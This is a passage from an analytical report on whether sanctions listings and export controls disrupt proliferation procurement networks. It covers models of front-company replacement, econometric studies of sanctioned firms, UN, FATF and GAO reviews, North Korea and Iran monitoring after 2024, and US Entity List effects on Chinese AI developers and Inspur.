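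The company secretaries adapted as well. Hongkong Tenyan, down the hall in Office 4, had served both the Liu network and fronts for PKGB, the Iranian buyer of drone parts. BIS listed its office in June 2024, and Tenyan moved to another building within about a month. HK Jinzhong, the secretary in Room 1605, left in January 2025, nine months before BIS listed the room. Listing did have some effect on Jinzhong's clients, since Jinzhong resigned as secretary to Unico and Micro Device about a month after the Treasury listed each of them. By then, however, banks and exporters could already find both names on the SDN List.

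### A simple model of replacement

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a front works for T months before officials list it and that the network then needs R months to replace it. If this cycle repeats, the share of time for which the network is disrupted is

R / (T + R).

Only the ratio of R to T matters, so listing fronts twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the time it takes to replace each one.

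For a shell company, the Hong Kong records suggest a T of about 18 months. A reasonable guess for R is one month, roughly how long Tenyan took to move. The network is then out of action for 1/19 of the time, or about 5 percent. For a hub, T can be 84 months, because Hongxiang kept working for its North Korean bank for about seven years after the bank was listed, until prosecutors exposed the firm. Nobody has measured R for a hub. If R is two years, the network is out of action for 24/108 of the time, or 22 percent.

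A higher middleman's fee further reduces what the buyer can get. If the fee rises from 10 percent of the price of the goods to 25 percent, which is close to what Hongxiang made on its fertiliser deal, a fixed budget buys 88 percent (1.10/1.25) of what it bought before. The last column of the table combines the two effects, assuming the buyer loses any money it cannot spend during a gap.

| Invented case | T, months | R, months | Time disrupted | Goods lost, including the higher fee |
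|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell listed after a year and a half | 18 | 1 | 5% | 17% |
| Shell listed after eight years | 96 | 1 | 1% | 13% |
| Hub exposed after seven years | 84 | 24 | 22% | 32% |
| Hub exposed after two years | 24 | 24 | 50% | 56% |

If the buyer can save its money and spend it later, the gaps only delay purchases, and the loss is 12 percent in every row. Most of the loss for shell companies therefore comes from the fee. Few listings come with a record of what the middleman charged, so studies that count only new company names may miss the larger effect.

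The higher fee may also buy better service, as Park and Walsh argue. Suppose officials used to stop one order in five after the buyer had paid, and the more expensive middleman loses only one order in twenty. The buyer then gets about 4.5 percent more for its money, despite the higher fee. If the new middleman lost more than one order in eleven, the buyer would be worse off. A middleman who is paid only on delivery bears this risk and presumably charges for it. The interviews do not contain the numbers needed to tell whether sanctions helped or hurt North Korea's purchasing.

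Spare fronts weaken the effect further. If a network has two shells that officials find independently, both are out of action about 0.3 percent of the time, or one day a year. With a replacement already in place, as Chinpo was for Ocean Maritime Management, R is zero. Listing a shared address could help, even though the company secretary can move in a month, because it can affect a front and its spares on the same day.

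### Whack-a-mole or a few hubs

Critics often compare listing to whack-a-mole because new companies replace the listed ones. The comparison is fair for shell companies. If a shell takes one month to replace, officials would have to list each one about three and a half months after it started work to cause as much disruption as exposing the hub did after seven years. None of the four Hong Kong companies was listed nearly that quickly. The Wisconsin Project accepts that following company secretaries from office to office could also look like whack-a-mole, but replies that each address listing covers many more companies.

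C4ADS argues that officials should target the hubs. A later C4ADS study took the same view, concluding, according to NK News, that North Korea's reliance on foreign facilitators left its networks open to disruption. In the model, sanctioning a hub is worth much more than sanctioning a shell, but only if the hub takes longer to replace, and the evidence for that is indirect. When the United States sanctioned Hongxiang in September 2016, other large traders were already in the market, including Zhicheng, which had been the biggest Chinese importer of North Korean goods since 2014. Customs records cannot show whether these traders also had fronts abroad or held money for a sanctioned bank.

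Hubs are also harder to remove. Hongxiang's owner was a prominent businesswoman, and the Chinese authorities detained her. If large traders pay for local protection, as Park maintains, outside governments may need Beijing's help to stop them, and waiting for that help lengthens T. Even so, a rare success against a hub probably does more than sanctioning many shell companies one after another, provided officials don't let the hub operate for a decade while they prepare the case.

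Better data could settle much of this. For each front, researchers would need the dates of its first and last orders, and the date when someone else next placed an order for the same user. Bank payment records could supply these dates and would show whether the next front was new or had been buying all along. Invoices and ledgers would show what the middleman charged before and after a listing. If a weapons programme's orders stopped for many months after it lost a hub, then resumed at higher prices, that would support C4ADS's view. Orders from another company to the same suppliers within weeks, at about the same price, would support the critics.

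Walsh complained that governments counted a sanctions resolution as a success once it had passed, which he compared to judging a medicine by the number of prescriptions. A fairer test could start with the 1,400 entities at the sixteen addresses BIS listed in 2024. BIS listed the addresses whether or not investigators had noticed a particular company there, so the group should include firms that stopped trading as well as those that carried on. Hong Kong's register could show which companies moved, dissolved or stayed, and shipping records could show which kept receiving controlled parts.

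## Statistical studies of listed firms and banks

Economists have already run tests of this kind on other sanctions lists. They compare the listed firms, including those that nobody later caught evading, with similar firms that no government listed. The usual method, difference in differences, takes the change in the listed firms minus the change in the unlisted ones:

Estimated effect = (L2 − L1) − (U2 − U1)

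L1 and L2 are the listed firms' average revenue before and after the listing, and U1 and U2 are the same averages for unlisted firms. Suppose both groups average $100 million before the listing. In a bad year that follows, the unlisted firms' average falls to $90 million and the listed firms' to $80 million. The listed firms lost $20 million, but they would have lost $10 million anyway, so the estimated effect of the listing is a loss of $10 million.

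The calculation is right only if listed and unlisted firms would have changed by the same amount without the listing, and if the listing does not affect the unlisted firms. The next table shows what happens when it does affect them. In each row, the listing costs a listed firm $10 million.

| What the listing does to an unlisted firm | Change in listed firm | Change in unlisted firm | Estimated effect |
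|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$20 million | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| It takes over the listed firm's lost orders | −$20 million | $0 | −$20 million |
| Nervous banks and suppliers avoid it too | −$20 million | −$15 million | −$5 million |

When the unlisted firm takes over the lost orders, the estimate is twice the true effect. Yet a customer that buys from both firms still gets $180 million of goods, the same as without the listing. If that customer is a missile programme, the estimate would indicate serious harm from a measure that did not reduce the programme's supplies. If a hundred unlisted firms shared the extra orders, the estimate would be nearly right, at $10.1 million, but the programme would still get the same amount of goods.

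Over-compliance has the opposite effect on the estimate. It hurts the unlisted firms as well, so the gap between the groups understates the damage.

The choice of targets can also distort estimates. Governments often list companies in strategic industries, which may be growing faster than other industries. If a firm on course to grow by 30 percent grows by 10 percent after its listing, and unlisted firms also grow by 10 percent, the estimated effect is zero even though the listing reduced the firm's growth by 20 percentage points. Rodríguez (2023), in *Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts*, warns of a similar problem with countries, since those most likely to face sanctions may already have been heading for trouble. He adds that markets can fall before sanctions begin because investors expect them, so figures from before the sanctions may already include some of the harm.

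### Russian firms after 2014

The most detailed estimates for individual firms come from US and EU sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea. Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, identified 584 targets and found company accounts for 545 of them. Some were firms that the governments had named, and others had a sanctioned businessman as a large shareholder, manager or director. Ahn, who worked at the US State Department, and Ludema added 2,392 subsidiaries and compared the whole group with about 78,000 other firms from 2012 to 2016. Their equation was

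ln(y) = α + λ + βd + ε

where y is a firm's revenue in a given year. The term α is a constant for that firm, and λ is a constant for its country, industry and year, which removes shocks such as the fall in the oil price. The variable d changes from 0 to 1 when the firm comes under sanctions, so β is the estimated effect, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

Sanctioned firms lost about 26 percent of their revenue relative to unsanctioned firms (β = −0.30). The standard error implies a 95 percent range of 17 to 34 percent. Sanctioned firms also lost about half of their assets (45 to 55 percent) and about 35 percent of their employees (31 to 39 percent). Sanctions raised the probability that a firm would go out of business by 3 percentage points, compared with an exit rate of 0.8 percent a year among the other firms.

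The sanctioned firms were much larger than the others, with average revenue of about $696 million against $11 million. Ahn and Ludema therefore checked whether the two groups were growing at different rates before the sanctions, and found no significant difference in growth from 2012 to 2013. This check is weak because few firms had data for both years. Ahn and Ludema also matched each sanctioned firm with an unsanctioned one of similar size in the same industry group and country, and again found large losses.

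These averages combine very different measures. Many of the named firms faced only sectoral sanctions, which banned Americans from certain dealings with them, such as buying their new shares or long-term debt. Ahn and Ludema found a revenue loss of about 27 percent for firms under sectoral sanctions and 35 percent for firms associated with a sanctioned person. Firms that governments had blocked by name, the closest match to a proliferation listing, had no measurable loss of revenue. Their estimated change was a 17 percent gain, with a range from a 7 percent loss to a 48 percent gain. These blocked firms were somewhat more likely to go out of business.

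Ahn and Ludema suspect that over-compliance explains this result. The firms blocked by name were mostly arms makers and financial companies, and if foreign partners avoided those industries entirely, the unsanctioned firms in the comparison suffered too. When Ahn and Ludema used broader industry groups, they found that the blocked firms' assets fell by about 16 percent, though this was only weakly significant, and they still found no fall in revenue. Arms makers also sell largely to their own government, which had no reason to stop ordering. The result is a reason not to apply the 26 percent average to a missile supplier, but it is poor evidence that blocking is harmless.

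### State compensation

A government can also compensate sanctioned firms for their losses. In Ahn and Ludema's theoretical model, sanctions raise a firm's costs by cutting it off from some imported inputs, and the government covers the losses if it needs the firm's products badly enough. Bank Rossiya, for example, came under sanctions in 2014 and within about a month had the sole contract to service Russia's $36 billion domestic wholesale electricity market. VTB, another sanctioned bank, asked the state for $5.4 billion.

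Ahn and Ludema tested the idea by using official Russian lists to identify 374 strategic firms, 40 of which were under sanctions. Sanctioned firms that were not strategic lost about 27 percent of their revenue, while sanctioned strategic firms lost an estimated 1 percent. Because so few strategic firms were sanctioned, the size of the protection is very uncertain, and it could have offset anything from a small part of the loss to more than all of it. State ownership by itself made no significant difference.

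The model also predicts that compensation protects a firm's revenue but does not restore its output, because government money does not replace the missing imports. Ahn and Ludema had no production figures, so they used employment as a rough substitute. Sanctioned strategic firms still lost about 20 percent of their staff, roughly half the loss at other sanctioned firms, though the difference was only weakly significant. A compensated arms maker might therefore report healthy revenue while delivering fewer weapons.

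They estimate that compensating strategic firms for lost revenue cost Russia at least $13 billion, and argue that this shielding moves the cost of sanctions from the firm to the government. That may help coerce the government, if the expense makes it reconsider its policy. It does less to constrain weapons programs, because a government that puts weapons first can cut other spending to cover the expense.

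In a later version of the paper, Ahn and Ludema report larger losses in industries that depended on Western services. Ahn said in a talk, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI as *The Sword and the Shield*, that the estimated cost to the Russian economy was very large in 2014, smaller in 2015 and "completely gone" by 2016. The University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023) summarises research on the same period, which found that targeted firms had modest losses of revenue and employment, then adapted by reorganising subsidiaries, changing suppliers or asking the state for help.

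### Part-owned firms and foreign affiliates

Sanctions on Russian firms also affected companies that the legal restrictions did not cover. Ahn and Ludema found that minority-owned subsidiaries, which fall outside the 50 percent rule, lost moderately less than majority-owned ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They think foreign partners may have had trouble telling the two apart and so avoided both. Their 2017 draft has no usable figures for this result, because the table that should contain them repeats the overall estimates.

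Evidence from Iran points in the same direction. In *On Target?*, Draca, Garred and colleagues (2022) studied companies on the Tehran Stock Exchange with ties to two targets of nuclear sanctions: the Revolutionary Guards, a military force with large business interests, and Setad, a conglomerate under Iran's Supreme Leader. They measured the effect of sanctions by looking at which companies' shares rose when relief became more likely. The main event they studied was the interim nuclear agreement in Geneva in November 2013, which negotiators reached partly while the exchange was closed for the weekend.

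The study compared 50 companies tied to the Guards or Setad with 88 with no known connection. Over the two trading days after the breaks in the talks, the unrelated companies' shares rose by 0.65 percentage points a day more than usual. The companies with ties gained 1.26 points a day more than that, with a 95 percent range of about 0.5 to 2.0. Their total gain over the two days was 3.8 points, which added about $465 million to the value of the Guards' and Setad's holdings.

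These shares had done unusually badly in the weeks before the agreement, so part of the rise may have been a rebound. To check, Draca and colleagues followed news coverage of the negotiations from 2012 to 2015. Again, both groups gained when news of diplomacy increased, and companies tied to the Guards or Setad gained more. After Donald Trump's election victory in 2016 cast doubt on the nuclear deal, the same companies' shares fell further than the others'.

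Sanctions documents had directly identified only six of the 50 companies. The other 44 had a shareholder that those documents linked to the Guards or Setad, and these shareholders together owned about a third of the 44 by value. An ownership threshold of 50 percent would therefore have missed many of them. The six gained an extra 1.50 points a day and the 44 an extra 1.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies with more distant or less certain ties gained about as much as unrelated ones. Investors apparently expected sanctions relief to help direct holdings of the Guards and Setad, even minority ones, but expected no special benefit for companies further down the ownership chain.

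It is harder to tell which sanctions had been holding these companies back, because the Geneva talks were about the whole set of sanctions on Iran, including broad restrictions on trade and finance. The gains therefore do not measure the effect of listing a company by name. The gain investors expect from lifting sanctions may also differ from the loss that imposing them caused.

A bank's foreign affiliates may keep lending when the parent has to stop. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) uses eleven sanctions episodes between 2002 and 2015 to compare German banks' lending in countries with and without sanctioned parties. Banks inside Germany cut their positions in the sanctioned countries by 38 percent. German branches and subsidiaries elsewhere made no change on average, but those in places with low financial standards increased their lending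 relative to other affiliates. The effects were stronger when only the EU had imposed the sanctions than when the UN had.

Efing and colleagues, joined by Manju Puri for the published version, put the cut inside Germany at about 37 percent. They conclude that the foreign affiliates increased their lending. Some of these affiliates were in countries that had not imposed the sanctions, so the loans may have been legal there. Lending also rose at affiliates in countries that had imposed the same sanctions as Germany but had weak institutions and anti-crime policies. This fits what happened at the Iranian banks' subsidiaries in London, Bahrain and Hamburg, where local authorities largely decided what continued.

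In this study, the business moved to another part of the same banking group. An estimate based only on offices in Germany would therefore overstate how much credit the sanctioned countries lost. The figures cover lending to whole countries, including borrowers who were not on any sanctions list, so they do not show that any affiliate lent to a sanctioned party.

US export controls on Chinese companies have also affected customers they did not legally cover. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) finds that American suppliers stop selling to Chinese buyers when controls hit their Chinese customers. An earlier version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, finds that these suppliers were also more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target, and finds no evidence that they moved the business back to the United States or to friendly countries.

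This is good evidence that export controls cut off direct supply from American companies, but it doesn't show whether the Chinese customers found the same products elsewhere. It also makes unlisted Chinese companies a doubtful comparison group for listed ones, since some of them lost American suppliers too.

Research spending and patents are even harder to interpret than sales. A listed firm that can no longer buy a component may spend heavily on designing its own. It would then file more patents because the restriction had hurt it, and researchers could infer little from the increase about how good the substitute was or when it would be ready.

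### Sanctioned Bitcoin addresses

Researchers can observe some transactions directly because the Bitcoin network records every transfer publicly. A Bitcoin address works roughly like an account number, except that no bank holds the money or can freeze it. OFAC has put these addresses on the SDN List since 2018.

Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, traced 387 cryptocurrency addresses belonging to 43 sanctioned people and companies. Most of the 43 were sanctioned for cybercrime, drugs or election interference. By February 2024, 21 had stopped receiving money at those addresses and 25 had stopped sending it. Seven moved funds within a week of being sanctioned.

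The amounts fell far more sharply. Traffic at the cybercrime group's addresses fell from about $8.3 billion before listing to $3 million afterwards. At addresses listed under one of the North Korea programmes, it fell from $240 million to $209,000. At addresses the United States had listed as belonging to weapons proliferators, it fell from about $26,000 in 97 transactions to $1,000 in eight.

Zola and colleagues had no comparison group, and they counted all activity before each listing but only a limited period after it. They also followed only the listed addresses. A user can create a new Bitcoin address in seconds, so the owner of an inactive address may have stopped trading or moved to a new one, much as LIMMT asked customers to pay a new company. Anyone can send money to an address without its owner's consent, so the 18 parties that kept sending are better evidence of continued use than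 the 22 that kept receiving.

Those who continued did little to hide it. After the listings, 331 of the 340 identified addresses that dealt directly with them belonged to exchanges, which convert cryptocurrency into other money and often have to verify their customers' identities. But more than 90 percent of the addresses in direct contact were unidentified, so the real share of exchanges could be quite different.

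### From a firm's losses to a weapon's delay

| Study | What the researchers measured | Main result | Link to weapons proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Ludema | Accounts of sanctioned Russian firms | 26% loss of revenue (range 17–34%) | None; the sanctions concerned Ukraine |
| Draca and colleagues | Iranian share prices when sanctions relief became likelier | Extra gain of 1.26 points a day (range 0.5–2.0) | Nuclear sanctions, but a sample without nuclear suppliers |
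| Efing and colleagues | German banks' lending in sanctioned countries | Cut of 37–38% in Germany; no change or an increase at affiliates | Financial sanctions in general |
| Crosignani and colleagues | American suppliers' ties with Chinese customers | Suppliers dropped targeted customers and some others | Controls on advanced technology |
| Zola and colleagues | Transactions at listed Bitcoin addresses | 25 of 43 parties stopped sending | A small group of listed proliferators |

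Only the Iranian study is mainly about a proliferation case, and its main sample excludes companies that took part in the nuclear programme, because a nuclear deal would also change how much the programme bought from them. Draca and colleagues asked whether sanctions gave Iran's leaders a financial reason to negotiate, which is a question about coercion. The study cannot show whether Iran had trouble buying centrifuge parts.

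The small front companies in the case histories are also nearly impossible to study this way, because researchers need reliable accounts from before and after a listing. A Hong Kong shell that officials list about 18 months after its registration may have no useful accounts, and its owner can simply abandon it. The statistical results therefore apply mostly to established companies with offices, employees and lenders.

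Even accurate revenue figures don't show whether sanctions delayed a firm's weapons. For example, a factory might earn $80 million a year from trucks and $20 million from missile launchers. After it is listed, foreign buyers cancel $26 million of truck orders, and the factory moves the idle workers to the launcher line. A second listed factory keeps all its revenue because the state covers its losses, but it can't get a foreign bearing it needs and delivers its launchers nine months late. A study of revenue would record 26 percent harm at the first factory and none at the second.

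A study of whether sanctions delay weapons programmes would need to measure output, as Rodríguez did for Venezuelan oil. In August 2017 the United States barred Venezuela and its state-owned companies from issuing or refinancing debt. Rodríguez compared oil production at joint ventures in the same region, and found that it suffered more at those that had previously relied on loans from their foreign partners than at those that had never had such loans. The equivalent figures for weapons programmes are secret, so researchers have had to study the finances of companies connected to them.

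## Cross-country datasets and official reviews

Other researchers compare whole sanctions programmes against countries. They can't see secret production figures either, so they judge from the record of each case whether the measures did what governments wanted. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and practitioners associated with Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho, did this for UN sanctions. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, its database covers all 23 of the UN's targeted sanctions programmes against countries between 1991 and 2014.

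### How the consortium scored UN sanctions

The Security Council often changes its measures, and its reasons for them, while sanctions are in force. The consortium therefore split the 23 programmes into 63 episodes and judged each one separately. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, a report on an earlier version with 56 episodes, describes more than 280 variables for each episode, plus a written summary of every case. The researchers assessed coercion, constraint and signalling separately because the Council often pursues more than one at once.

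Biersteker and van Bergeijk report, in a chapter on what makes sanctions work, that UN targeted sanctions succeeded on average in fewer than one in four instances. In an older Peterson Institute for International Economics database of almost 200 cases, sanctions succeeded about one time in three. Eckert told The Brown Daily Herald, a student newspaper, that targeted sanctions did better at constraining and signalling than at changing policy (*Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions*, 2013). If so, the UN's success rate for changing policy was below its average. The Peterson figure concerns policy goals, so a comparison limited to policy change would probably show a wider gap.

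The better results for constraint also need careful reading, because the consortium's definition includes raising a target's costs and forcing it to change strategy, as well as denying it critical goods or funds. LIMMT, the Chinese supplier to Iran's missile programme, changed strategy when it asked customers to pay a new company, and an assessor could fairly count that as constraint even if every shipment arrived.

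Iran and North Korea were both under UN sanctions in this period, but the data end too early to settle either case. They cover the interim agreement with Iran of November 2013 but miss the full nuclear deal of July 2015, the best candidate for successful coercion. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments, lists ten relevant Council resolutions on North Korea, six of them from 2016 and 2017, after the data end. Coercion plainly failed there, since the Council demanded an end to nuclear testing in 2006 and North Korea then tested more devices. It had also fired more than 120 ballistic missiles by the end of 2017.

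An episode also combines several measures. A country may face an arms embargo, trade limits and asset freezes on listed companies in the same years, and a single score for constraint cannot show how much the freezes contributed.

### States that never start a programme

Studies of imposed sanctions leave out the governments that changed course to avoid them. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such studies therefore miss the main achievement of sanctions. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and Washington began to sanction proliferating states regularly. Miller finds that since then sanctions have deterred other states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way.

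An invented example shows how large the omission could be. Ten governments consider building a bomb. Six depend heavily on American trade and drop the idea. The other four depend on it less and go ahead. The United States sanctions all four, and one gives up. A study of imposed sanctions would show one success in four cases. If fear of sanctions also stopped the first six, the policy worked in seven cases out of ten.

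The argument is weakest on the motives of those six. Some may have wanted to keep an American security guarantee, or found that they couldn't afford a bomb. If none of them cared about sanctions, the policy worked in one case out of ten, yet the visible history would be the same. Miller therefore has to rely on patterns across many countries, such as the fall in the rate at which states pursued nuclear weapons. Reviewers of his later book were largely persuaded. One reviewer, Julia MacDonald, called his emphasis on US sanctions "convincing" and well supported, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*.

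Miller's argument gives only limited support to sanctioning individual companies. A government considering whether to build a nuclear weapon fears for its whole relationship with the United States, and the listing of one trader is a small part of that. Companies can also be deterred, as with the large Chinese financial firms that hired staff to keep out North Korean customers. But deterring a company achieves less than persuading a state to give up the weapon, because the programme still exists and another trader can fill the order.

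A threat also works less well if the target doubts that complying will bring relief. Miller (2019), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, recommends prompt relief, government export guarantees, clearer rules on what business is legal afterwards and, in some cases, lifting non-nuclear sanctions too. US diplomats spent months looking for a bank to return North Korea's $25 million, which suggests that such promises are hard to keep once banks are frightened.

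### What the Financial Action Task Force rates

A listing can deter or constrain people abroad only if governments there apply it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and its regional partner bodies assess how well countries do so. Of the 194 members they had assessed by April 2025, only 26 had laws that fully met the standard for freezing the assets of UN-listed proliferators, according to FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025).

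Assessors also rate how well each country applies these sanctions in practice, on a four-step scale. According to a guide by the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission, the second-highest grade, "substantial", still leaves room for moderate improvements, while the lowest, "low", means that a country achieves the outcome to a negligible extent or not at all. Only 16 percent of countries received one of the top two grades. The share was 45 percent among FATF's 38 members and 10 percent among the other 156 countries.

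These shares give every country equal weight. A missile programme needs only a few places with good banks, busy ports and lax controls, so the world average could improve a great deal without closing any route the programme uses.

One rating covers law and the other covers financial sanctions, including whether banks find and freeze a listed party's money. Neither covers goods. A port could be rated well because its banks freeze every account in a listed name, even if an unlisted front company there pays cash for pressure gauges and ships them to a missile plant. A neighbour whose customs officers stop the gauges could be rated badly because its legal process for freezing an account takes months.

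A count of frozen accounts is hard to interpret, because a country that has frozen nothing may have no proliferators or may never have looked for them. Nearly half of the countries that answered FATF's questionnaire did not confirm whether they had weaknesses that proliferators could exploit, and six more concluded that they had none. Some countries cited the absence of known cases, which is weak evidence if the government has not investigated.

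The UN's North Korea list is also badly out of date. As of mid-2025, the Security Council had not added a name to it for almost a decade. FATF gives wigs and false eyelashes as an example of trade the list does not cover. These products made up nearly 60 percent of North Korea's exports to one neighbouring country in the first half of 2024. UN sanctions do not ban buying them, but the trading companies that make them answer to listed organisations, and foreign buyers may not know this.

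### What American agencies measure

US officials have intelligence and trade data that FATF's assessors lack, and auditors have long pressed them to assess what sanctions achieve. By January 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended more work on the impact of the Iran sanctions. The Washington Institute's *GAO Misleads on Iran Sanctions* (2008) welcomed that recommendation but disputed other parts of the audit. It warned that isolating the effect of one sanction requires intelligence as well as public financial data, and that effects often take a long time to appear.

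GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2019) reported that the Treasury, State and Commerce departments had studied what sanctions did to a target's economy or trade but had not determined whether sanctions worked, which they were not required to do.

For *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), GAO analysed economic data and agency records and interviewed 11 outside experts and former officials. It concluded that export restrictions had hindered Russia from obtaining technology critical to its war effort but had not completely prevented it. Unlike FATF's grades, this conclusion is about supply. However, it covers the combined controls of the United States and its allies, with no separate result for the companies they had named.

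GAO also found that the agencies had broad goals but no measurable targets. Kyiv Post reports that the agencies had no clear way to tell whether asset freezes were deterring illicit activity, although governments had frozen billions of dollars. GAO recommended that the agencies set targets and measure progress. Commerce and Treasury agreed, and State agreed in part.

If officials set a goal of freezing more money each year, they could meet it without delaying any missiles. A goal such as halving Russia's monthly imports of a particular bearing within a year would be harder to meet, but it would let officials see when a listing had only moved the trade to another company.

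The U.S. Treasury Department's latest proliferation financing assessment, from March 2026, describes threats and weaknesses so that banks and officials know where to look. The Treasury found that the weaknesses it identified in 2024 had persisted and that Chinese people and companies were playing a wider part in evasion. Their growing role could mean that earlier listings had closed other routes, or that the listings had failed to deter Chinese middlemen. The Treasury also notes that the United States now designates illicit fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction. Future totals of U.S. action against such weapons may therefore include action against drug cartels, which would make the totals a worse measure of pressure on missile and nuclear suppliers.

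### North Korea after the UN Panel

Outsiders learned about networks such as Glocom, the North Korean radio seller, largely through the UN Panel of Experts. The Security Council created the Panel in 2009 to help its sanctions committee investigate violations. Many governments used the Panel's twice-yearly reports to assess their own risks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate in March 2024, and it closed soon afterwards.

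Eleven states set up the MSMT in October 2024 to continue the Panel's work: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The team doesn't need a Security Council vote, so Russia can't end it with a veto. But it relies on public sources and on information from its members, which also impose sanctions on North Korea, so readers in other countries may trust its findings less.

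The team's first two reports covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia (May 2025) and cyber theft and North Korean IT workers abroad (October 2025), according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Publishing the October report did not stop the thefts. The US State Department said in January 2026 that North Korea had stolen another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months after the report came out, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

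*The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026), the MSMT's third report, estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The UN had required every country to send such workers home by 2019. Some 10,000 to 20,000 left China between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived there between January 2025 and January 2026.

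The wide ranges show how little outsiders can see, even with intelligence from eleven governments. Before publication, the team told 35 countries that it had found North Korean workers on their territory, and it printed replies that contained new information. Advance notice lets each government correct an error or expel the workers, but it also warns any official who is protecting them.

In late October 2026 the eleven states and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activity and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). North Korea replied that sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state. The team's work can evidently support new listings. But so far none of its reports has been mainly about who buys weapon parts for North Korea,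 which is where the Panel's findings were most useful for judging company listings.

### Iran's disputed listings

UN listings on Iran came back through an unusual voting rule known as snapback. When the Security Council endorsed the nuclear deal in 2015, it agreed that any participant in the deal could report a serious breach. The Council would then have 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If no such resolution passed, the old sanctions would return automatically. Vetoing the resolution would therefore restore the sanctions, and no member could veto their return.

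France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on September 27. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, member states must again freeze the assets of people and organisations involved in Iran's nuclear and missile work. The restored measures also call on them to closely watch Iranian banks on their territory and refuse new Iranian bank offices.

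Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council that the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran had never taken place and that the old resolutions were not back in force, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News (*Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*). Russia and China both argue that the Council's role ended when the 2015 resolution expired on October 18, 2025. Britain's ambassador maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026)).

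The dispute has left the UN with almost no means of checking who applies the listings. By September 2026 the Council's Iran sanctions committee had no chair and had not met once in the year since its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The monitoring panel never started work because China and Russia rejected the eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed in April. On September 17 the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Eleven of the Council's 15 members voted for the extension, which gives a rough idea of who accepts the listings but doesn't show whether those governments have frozen any assets.

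National measures continued. On the day of the veto, the United States acted against two companies it accused of helping Iran evade sanctions through digital currency, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*.

The effect of sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme has become even harder to judge. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN inspectors have since been unable to verify what happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If the programme has slowed, the bombing is a more obvious cause than asset freezes on trading companies.

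For company listings, the legal dispute probably matters most in China. Several of the front companies that bought drone parts for Iran were registered in Hong Kong. If Hong Kong's authorities follow Beijing's view, a local bank has no UN duty to freeze an Iranian buyer's account, and its main reason to refuse the business is the risk of losing access to dollars.

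## What happened to AI developers and server makers after listing

The US has restricted Chinese AI companies mainly through export controls and has made little use of the threat of cutting off their access to dollars. Since 2019 BIS has put several AI developers and server makers on the Entity List, so suppliers usually need a licence to send them US-made processors, software or unpublished technical know-how. Some entries also apply the foreign direct product rule, which can cover processors made in Taiwan.

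A listed AI company can still sell shares, borrow money, hire engineers and buy chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei. US export rules do not cover published research, so its staff can read the same papers as their competitors and build on openly released models. American customers can generally keep using the company's own models.

The United States bans sales of the most advanced American chips to every company in China, listed or not. Listing a Chinese AI developer therefore mainly cuts it off from less powerful chips and ordinary components that unlisted competitors may still buy. The harm to the developer depends a good deal on whether a subsidiary or a friendly company can buy them instead.

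### Inspur and its subsidiaries

Inspur Group, majority-owned by Shandong province, is one of the world's largest server makers. It depended heavily on American parts, and in 2019 its publicly traded subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information, spent about 17.9 billion yuan on Intel components, or 37.5 percent of its total expenses (TechNode, 2020). In 2020 the Pentagon listed Inspur as a company under Chinese military control. Intel briefly stopped shipping to it, then resumed because the list did not ban sales.

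BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List on March 2, 2023, for seeking American goods to support China's military modernisation. Data Center Dynamics reported that shares in an Inspur subsidiary fell 10 percent, and predicted that US suppliers would pause their dealings with Inspur.

But BIS had named only the parent. Inspur directly owned shares in about 30 firms, and its joint venture with Cisco was under three layers of companies, according to the Taipei Times (2023). AMD told investors it was seeking clarification of the rules, and the Commerce Department said it was reviewing the entry, according to *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China's Inspur* (Reuters, carried by Free Malaysia Today, 2023). People familiar with the discussions told the Taipei Times that a fix might take several weeks, but it took two years.

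In the meantime, Intel and IBM resumed business with the subsidiaries, according to TechRepublic. Reuters said in a March 2025 report on BusinessLIVE that it could not immediately determine whether Nvidia and AMD had kept dealing with them. Such sales were legal if the goods were for a subsidiary's own use. The publicly traded subsidiary's revenue rose from nearly $10 billion in 2021 to roughly $16 billion in 2024, which also suggests that supplies continued.

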